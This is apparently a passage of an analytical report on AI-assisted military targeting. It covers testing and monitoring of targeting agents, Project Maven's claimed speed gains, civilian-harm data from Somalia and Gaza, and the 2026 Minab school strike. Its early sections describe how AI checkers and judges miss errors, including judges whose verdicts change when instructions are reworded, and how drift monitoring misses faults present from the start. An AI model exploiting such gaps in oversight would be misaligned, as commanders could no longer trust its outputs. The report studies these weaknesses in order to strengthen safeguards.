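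Variation between runs also makes improvements hard to demonstrate, because a commander who sees one impressive demonstration may have seen an unusually good run. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal differences between runs.

A broad claim such as "this system is reliable for command and control" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature: that an agent works within a defined role, that it took acceptable steps as well as reaching an acceptable answer, that a program enforces certain rules while it runs, and that the agent's results vary within a measured range. For example, testers might be able to claim that the targeting agent drafts folders for fixed structures from four named databases,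 cannot change the target list, and included every critical fact in 96 of 100 test runs. The 96-in-100 figure would apply only to the kinds of cases in the test.

The study's evidence is also limited. Richard and colleagues used public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods. They reasoned from the properties of agents without running tests, and most of the remedies they discuss have not yet been tried in military command. One could also object that armies trust human staffs without proof of this kind, even though people also remember, adapt and choose their own sources. But armies keep supervising and retraining officers after they qualify, and Richard and colleagues similarly propose that the decision to field an agent should be a continuing one.

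### Safeguards and the errors they miss

Traceable sources help against several of these failures. If every observation keeps an identifier through each summary, software can detect that two reports come from the same drone flight and count them once. A planner can also check the original wording and find the word "possible". Xie and colleagues built a layer that traces where claims came from before agents pass them on, and it kept the planted falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The origin must be recorded when an agent first creates an item, but Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom do this.

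A trace normally covers only what the agent used, but a program could also list what the agent left out. If 300 reports mention the bridge and the summary cites 40, the program can search the other 260 for words such as "hospital", "school" or "market". That search would probably have found the civil affairs note, but it would miss a danger nobody had thought to search for, or a report that never entered the database.

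Expiry dates address stale data if they run from the time of the observation, not the latest copy. A bridge pier's position may stay valid for years, a traffic pattern for a few days, and a mobile launcher's location for minutes. Someone has to set these limits and decide whether an expired item blocks approval or only triggers a warning. Blocking is safer, but during heavy fighting it could lead tired staff to renew items without checking them. Data can also become wrong before it expires, for example when a brigade leaves an hour after the last photograph.

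Hard constraints are rules that a separate program enforces before an agent's output takes effect. The program could refuse to send a strike order without a validation record, or reject every weapon option that would destroy the piers. The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports using fixed fields for such rules. Asking the models in ordinary language to respect the limits only partly worked. With an explicit list of who could receive each fact, neither of the two main models leaked anything in its 48 cases. When the experimenters put wrong entries in the list, facts leaked in 44 of 48 cases. A fixed field can carry the rule about the piers reliably from step to step, but if an agent enters the rule incorrectly, every later step will enforce the mistake.

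A software checker, like a second human reviewer, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks, so a second copy of the same model is a poor choice. Richard and colleagues discuss separate agents that inspect each handoff and can catch missing fields or impossible values, but may pass a well-formed statement that is false. They also cite a benchmark in which no AI judge assessed agents well across all types of task, and other work in which rewording the instructions changed the judges' verdicts. They recommend validating such judges before anyone relies on them, and using them more to sort cases for review than to certify a system. Buying models from different suppliers reduces the risk that all of a headquarters' agents fail together, though the models may still share an outdated database.

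Monitoring after fielding can reveal changes that the original tests could not cover. Testers first run the agent many times on the same task to learn how much its output normally varies. They can then keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its output with that of the agent in service. The copy is frozen because a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline. A large difference would trigger a new test, as would replacing the model or adding another agent.

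Monitoring of this kind detects change, so it would miss a fault present from the start. An agent that has always ignored civil affairs reports would look stable. Engineers of dependable systems test for such faults by injecting known errors and tracing their effects. A headquarters could do the same in an exercise by deleting the note about the hospital from the first summary and following the package through the later steps. If the package reaches the commander with no mention of civilians, none of the later steps can recover a missing report, and at least one needs direct access to the original files.

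## What the record of war shows

A headquarters can plant errors in an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch. Public figures on real operations mostly cover how many people did the work, how many targets they struck and how fast. There is much less evidence on how often they were wrong, and journalists and monitoring groups have gathered most of it.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

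The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding objects, narrowing them down to lawful targets, assigning them to units and firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with the support of more than 2,000 staff.

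Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. But the study is about how the Army and its suppliers built the software, and it does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or something that includes accuracy. It is also unclear whether the 20 people include the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. Practice targets are also easier than real ones because no civilians live near them.

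Much of the saving may have little to do with AI. Before Maven, the Army's artillery planners had no easy access to satellite images and passed requests along by hand. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, as saying that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could analyse about 33 times as much material without judging any single target better.

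Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. For a cell of 20, that would leave 72 seconds per decision if the members worked separately. One advantage of this goal over a strike count is that it includes decisions to dismiss a target. The soldiers also switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Their willingness to distrust the software is encouraging, but a box around the wrong object on a screen is easier to notice than a report missing from a summary.

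### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. But Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were within range and how many target files staffs had finished before the war.

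By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" these strikes, but did not estimate how many would have happened without the two systems.

In Manson's book, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised an extract from the book, gives the same gains as daily totals of fewer than 100 targets at first, 1,000 with image recognition and 5,000 with language models. US forces took at least 40 days to strike 13,000 targets, an average of no more than 325 a day. At 5,000 a day, they would have taken less than three days. So the 5,000 is probably the number of targets the software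 could process. Something else set the pace of the war, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth attacking.

Stanley makes two further claims about speed in his written testimony. He says that Maven and the data platform cut "targeting timelines" from days to seconds, and that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. He defines neither measure, but they are unlikely to be the same, because the gains differ so much. For example, going from two days to ten seconds is about 17,000 times faster, while going from two weeks to four hours is 84 times faster. Central Command makes a more modest claim, as Manson reports it, that AI helps to speed up processes that used to take hours or days, sometimes to as little as seconds. A search for every record of one building could easily take seconds, but a full legal review could not.

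None of this measures whether the strikes achieved anything. Manson points out that the United States had not reached its stated aims in Iran by early April, despite the huge number of targets struck.

### How much of this was the work of agents

Hegseth ordered Agent Network in January 2026, shortly before the war, but in June the Pentagon was still planning to deploy its first targeting agents. The strike figures therefore probably contain no evidence about those agents, though they do cover a period when language models were running inside Maven. In an NPR interview excerpted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, a journalist said Claude could help with every step of preparing a target except the final approval, including planning courses of action and pairing weapons with targets.

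The Pentagon wants to give these tasks to agents, but the journalist does not make clear whether Claude worked on them as an agent or only answered single questions. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets involved a language model.

Maven's developers told Manson in 2023 and 2024 that people used to be involved at six points in the decision cycle. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of these points and left them supervising at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Maven has since come to use language models more widely, so people may now do even less of the work.

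### Somalia before and after Maven

The only before-and-after study of civilian harm concerns a much older version of the software. In December 2017 the Pentagon took Maven's image recognition to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, using the records of Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm. The Intercept published a partner version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives these counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

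| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and did not claim that Maven caused the increase. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in the number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

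The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The share went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true share had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

The records also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the data on strikes before 2019, so the way researchers found and recorded incidents may have changed partway through the second period. The study's total of at least 104 deaths in four years is also surprisingly high, since the same Airwars page gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The 91 includes only deaths that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The study presumably adds incidents with weaker evidence, which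 makes its total more reasonable as a minimum for reported deaths than for actual deaths.

### Looser rules and a faster campaign

The rules for strikes in Somalia changed nine months before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty before a strike. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the standard for avoiding civilian harm fell to "reasonable certainty". Bot Mutiny lists two other changes from the Intercept article: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

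The timing suggests that these changes mattered more than the software. Amnesty counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, as reported by the Mail & Guardian. The count more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was absent until December, and rose by about a third in 2018, Maven's first full year.

Maven was also of little use in Somalia at first. Its early algorithms analysed each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off, and the software marked far too many things. Analysts found this distracting and, according to Manson, very quickly stopped using it. The project then sent someone familiar with the work of watching drone video, who persuaded them to try again. The software later detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, but Manson says it still worked very poorly for years afterwards.

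If analysts often ignored the software, the study can't establish much about its effect in either direction. It is weak evidence that AI raised civilian deaths, and equally weak evidence about what a better system would do. It is still a fair answer to the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, because supporting that claim would require figures showing that civilian deaths fell.

People also made mistakes for ordinary reasons during the second period. In 2018 a strike on a vehicle near El Buur killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The military's own review found that analysts felt pressure to strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023). It is not publicly known whether Maven was running that day.

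A better comparison would split the four years into three periods: before the rules changed, after the change but without Maven, and with both the new rules and Maven. It would be better still if the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used Maven. According to Bot Mutiny, the Intercept article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny mentions no figures to support this. When Amnesty presented its own findings on Somalia years earlier, US Africa Command replied that they "do not appear likely", citing intelligence it could not disclose.

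Repeating the study with today's software would be harder. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

### How long it takes to find an error

Some mistakes that don't show up in totals can be found only by investigating individual strikes. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the people inside as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi is right, the software worked as intended, since there was a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion from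 it. A test of detection accuracy would have counted the detection as a success.

Manson's book made Maven's role in that attack public only in 2026. The record is not much clearer for more recent strikes. In February 2024 US aircraft attacked sites in Iraq, and weeks later a senior US official spoke publicly about using AI to help identify the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation with Airwars, calls Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, the first civilian killed in strikes that the US military has acknowledged were AI-assisted. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that in late 2024 the military concluded that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not". This evidence does not establish that Maven identified the target whose destruction killed al-Rawi, or made an error in that case.

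Official findings on Yemen took even longer. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that three operations there in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) attributes more than 140 of those deaths to two attacks. If the Pentagon keeps to this timetable, its findings on the war with Iran will appear in the summer of 2027.

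Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. If that person spent one day on each of the 13,000 targets, with no days off, the work would take more than 35 years.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Before the war with Iran, most of the evidence in public debate about AI targeting came from Israel's campaign in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had since produced 100 in a day, half of which they attacked. In November 2023, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024, they reported on Lavender, which rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to an armed group.

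Six unnamed intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. If that error rate held for all 37,000, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people wrongly, though being marked did not always lead to an attack.

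The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a database can rank people and an officer in a hurry may skip the required check.

Later reporting confirmed more about the rules than about the software. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the military often failed to review civilian harm afterwards. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed. As in Somalia, the rules were loosened while the use of targeting software grew, so the death toll alone isn't enough to separate their effects. The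 20-second and 90% figures still rest on unnamed officers' accounts.

Abraham's sources described software that scored people and recommended targets from data others had chosen to collect, not language-model agents that pick their own sources and draft files. Their accounts are more relevant to how officers review targets, because an officer with 20 seconds could not check an agent's target package either.

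### What a strike count leaves out

The total number of strikes includes those that hit the wrong object, so catching a wrongly approved target lowers the total. If reviewers are judged by strikes alone, one who carelessly approves targets will appear more productive than a colleague who catches the mistakes.

More accurate software can lead to more mistakes if it also speeds up strikes. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day and four are wrong, an error rate of 4%. If new software halves that rate to 2% but raises the pace to 1,000 strikes a day, 20 will be wrong. This is one reason experts can disagree about AI and civilian harm without disputing the facts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict suggests AI could help militaries improve their record. But the Lieber Institute's *Warification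 and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised these systems for selecting and nominating targets, not for reducing civilian harm.

To judge correctness, outsiders would need at least four kinds of figures:

| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations, sorted by whether an agent, other software or a person proposed them | Which source makes most mistakes | Includes only the errors that somebody noticed |
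| Rejected packages, with the reasons | What the reviewers stop | Some rejected targets were sound |
| Errors found after strikes, with the number of strikes examined | What got past every check | Few examinations will find few errors |
| Time and independent sources for each target | Whether reviewers could have checked the file | Work done before the war may be missing |

Manson also wants the military to disclose the time and sources behind each decision. Some of these records may already exist, because people told Manson that these systems tag every piece of data so that investigators can trace it. If the tags identify the tool that created each entry, the Pentagon could also separate agents' nominations from the rest. People would still need to investigate causes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US officials blamed the strike on a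 school in Minab on human error rather than new technology.

Examining all 13,000 targets is unrealistic, but a random sample would give a useful estimate. Ten investigators, each spending two days per target, could examine 300 in 60 working days. If they found nine wrong strikes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, give or take about two percentage points, or roughly 140 to 640 wrong strikes in the whole campaign.

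## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. It is also the best-documented case in which AI-assisted targeting may have contributed to a disaster, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

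The two most detailed counts of the dead nearly agree. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Totals given in March were higher. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168 in a statement from his office (OHCHR, 2026). But Egypt Independent quotes Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 in all. One of these accounts may contain a copying error, since 168 is the total in Türk's statement but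 the number of children in the state media report.

The UN mission could not enter Iran. Its chair, Sara Hossain, explains in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that its report, which also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters, relied on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, experts and 75 documents from the Iranian government. The mission's count and the prosecutor's may therefore depend partly on the same records.

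### What the investigations have found

President Trump first blamed Iran, then suggested that Iran had Tomahawk missiles, which it is not known to possess. But the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) cites officials who said in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. That is close to an admission, but in September The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility.

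The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced a release date.

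The UN mission's report, published in September, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes its main findings. The mission rejected the possibility that a missile had missed the military site next door, and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, though they may not have known it was a school. The report cites civil society groups that consider failed verification and outdated intelligence the most likely explanation, and it calls the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

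Lawyers disagree about whether the mission proved its case. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that it did not. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is the attackers' state of mind, because the mission considers recklessness sufficient, but officers who sincerely believed the building was military may have been merely careless. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone had told them their information was old.

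### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Most public information about the building's later history in US files comes from leaks. Political Bytes (2026) recounts NPR's examination of old satellite images. TRT World summarises a New York Times report in which officials said where the coordinates came from. The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report about an analyst's missed note. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports what three unnamed sources told CNN. EconoTimes summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review.

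| When | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Walls went up between the school and the base | Established from satellite images (Political Bytes) |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst flagged the change, but the note went unseen | Reported findings of investigators (The Decoder) |
| By February 2026 | Military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility | Reported from unnamed people (EconoTimes) |
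| Shortly before the war | Senior officials received warnings that the target intelligence was years old, but the targets went onto a strike list anyway | Reported from three unnamed sources (Reed) |
| Before the strike | Central Command officers produced coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data | Reported from unnamed officials (TRT World) |
| Before the strike | Maven listed the site among its recommended targets for the first day | Reported from unnamed people; its importance is disputed (EconoTimes) |
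| Before the strike | No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Reported by Bloomberg (EconoTimes) |
| Before the strike | A person approved the attack | Very likely, but no name is public |
| 28 February | US missiles hit the school | Established, though not formally acknowledged |

None of these accounts gives the date of the record or image that targeting staff used. If the label was correct when it was written, it was at least nine years old. The walls were standing before the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, so its software can't have caused the original mistake.

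The 2019 note is the most troubling evidence because it suggests that the US government had the correct information for almost seven years. According to the Los Angeles Times, the note went unseen because the analyst's system and the targeting system did not exchange data. In March, investigators still did not know how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, had updated its own files. If it had, the correction did not reach Central Command. Otherwise, an officer who phoned the agency to confirm the target might have been given the same wrong information.

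The missed note may not explain everything. NPR also found that the strike hit a public health clinic, which new walls had separated from the base around 2024, five years after the analyst wrote the note. If the clinic was itself a target, targeting staff missed two changes to the site, one of them recent. That would suggest that nobody had compared new images with old ones for some time.

### Which checks existed

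Former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) thought the base had probably been a deliberate target, on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list and military lawyers examine it. If anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. People would also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision to compare satellite images more closely, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

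The comparison in this last check would have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance, but it began only if a person had already noticed an anomaly. A reviewer with an old image would see a military base that matched its description.

Albergotti's March article concluded that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's July report makes that conclusion harder to accept, at least as it applies to senior officials. Its sources said messages had warned those officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also describes repeated warnings. It is still unknown whether the warnings concerned Minab in particular or the whole database, which matters because a general notice that thousands of entries are old is easier to set aside than a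 message about one building. It is also unknown whether the people who reviewed the site saw the warnings.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose work might have revealed the school. Congress created an office in 2022 to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Hegseth cut it by about 90% soon after becoming defense secretary and fired many military lawyers, according to NPR (2026). ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on reducing civilian harm across the armed forces before the cuts, and that their plans included mapping civilians' locations in real time. Central Command had one person left on this work when the war began.

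The specialists' maps of civilian presence would have been relevant at Minab, because pupils and parents came and went at the school. One of their usual recommendations, to use precise weapons, would not have helped, since the missiles apparently hit what US forces had aimed at. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Even a full team might not have examined this site, because it would have had to choose among the thousand or so targets of the first day.

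No public account names the person who approved the target. The rules alone don't show who it was, because the joint force commander may delegate validation and the ranked list.

### Human decision, machine recommendation

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision.

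Bloomberg's sources also say that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Experimenters have tried to measure this tendency, known as automation bias, but the evidence here is the judgement of unnamed insiders. With Maven, work on lists of proposed targets took minutes rather than the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts.

The two views are compatible, because a person can make the final decision without checking the facts if a recommendation seems to show that someone or something has already checked them.

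Bloomberg's sources and Albergotti's disagree more seriously about the part AI played. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence and compile target lists. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. A simple internet search would have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But Albergotti's sources were describing what an AI system could have done if someone had asked it to check the site. If Bloomberg is right, the system that Central Command used relied on the old label and recommended the school.

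Bloomberg's sources are probably better placed to know, since they took part in the internal review and spoke months later. Albergotti relied on former officials and on people familiar with aspects of the campaign, less than three weeks after the strike. Either group may have had reasons to shift blame between the software and its users. Both accounts could be largely correct. In that case, people let the record go out of date, Maven presented it as a recommendation, and officers took that as a sign that the target was sound. Maven's logs could help settle how much its recommendation mattered, by showing whether the site was already on Central Command's list and how long anyone spent on its file.

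### Whether a language model took part

Claude was running inside Maven during the first days of the war, but its part in this strike is unknown. Albergotti describes its general role as quickly scanning and summarising relevant documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI had contributed, and that Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. But The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may differ only in wording, since a model that summarises files and helps rank sites has arguably "suggested" those at the top. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had any role at Minab.

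No public source says that Claude summarised the Minab file or that any language-model agent worked on it. The Pentagon launched Agent Network four months after the strike. The reported recommendation came from Maven as a whole, and Maven's other software could have put the school on the target list without a language model. Minab is therefore evidence about how staff use machine recommendations and old records, but it is not a known failure of an AI agent.

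The case is still relevant to agents because an agent drafting target folders would start from the same records and could copy the old label into a new document. An agent could also have found the 2019 note, but only if it had access to the system that stored it.

### The same record in a slower process

A headquarters without AI could also have attacked the school. The record was wrong before Maven existed, and the analyst's correction would have been just as hard to find by hand. A similar error occurred in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Targeting staff had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the embassy's old address.

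A slower process might still have improved the odds of someone noticing the school, because more people handle each file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person has a 10% chance of calling up a recent image and noticing the school. If six people handle the file, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them notices. If software does half the work and only three people handle the file, the chance falls to 27%. In this example, even the slower process would miss the school more often than not, and its advantage would disappear if all six people looked at the same stored image.

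Fewer strikes might also have helped. If commanders could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, roughly the pace CSIS considers possible before Maven, they might have left an old naval facility for later or never attacked it. But if they considered it urgent, they would have struck it that day anyway.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation here than it would be for a target found during the fighting, because the school was hit at the start of the war, from a list that staff had prepared beforehand. If comparing a new image with an old one takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or about three eight-hour days for 21 analysts. Staff could have used the hours that Maven saved on compiling the list to make these comparisons. If they did not, it was because of how they chose to use the time, and a slower headquarters with the same priorities might also have skipped the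 comparisons.

One strike can't show how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong, or whether it goes wrong more often than the older process. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and Minab became famous because so many children died there. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would have attracted little attention. But one case is enough to disprove a general assurance that safeguards prevent such mistakes. Lawyers examined the Pentagon's target lists, there was a last review before the attack, and a human very probably approved it, yet a school was still attacked.

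### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. The public description leaves out which records the software reads, what it compares them with, and what happens when it finds a problem, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks would have identified the school.

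Whether such a check is independent depends mostly on its data. A program that compared the target folder with the Defense Intelligence Agency's record would have found that the two agreed, and might have made officers more confident in a wrong label. A program that compared a new satellite image with one from 2013 would have had a good chance of finding the walls. Public listings, maps and school websites would also have been independent of the military record, but an enemy can manipulate them more easily. Iran could register a false school at a real base, so if a program finds a school listing, someone should review the target before anyone takes it off the target list.

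Automatic image comparison would remove the weakness in the earlier review, which depended on a person noticing something odd. But officers would have to resolve each flag. If the software flagged 300 of 1,000 sites and each took two hours, that would add 600 hours of work. If nobody has that time, officers may start to dismiss flags to finish the list.

Central Command could test the new checks on the Minab record by giving the software only the information available on 27 February, without identifying the site as a school, and seeing whether it flags the site. Because the developers now know the site is a school, the test should also include other sites that changed from military to civilian use and bases that are still active. Officers would also need to know how often the software flags valid targets by mistake.

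If CNN's sources are right, people had warned senior officials before the February strike that the intelligence was old, and the targets went onto the list anyway. An AI check that only produces another warning might not keep such targets off the list either. A stronger safeguard would be to keep any target with old data off a strike list until a named person has examined recent evidence and recorded what it showed.
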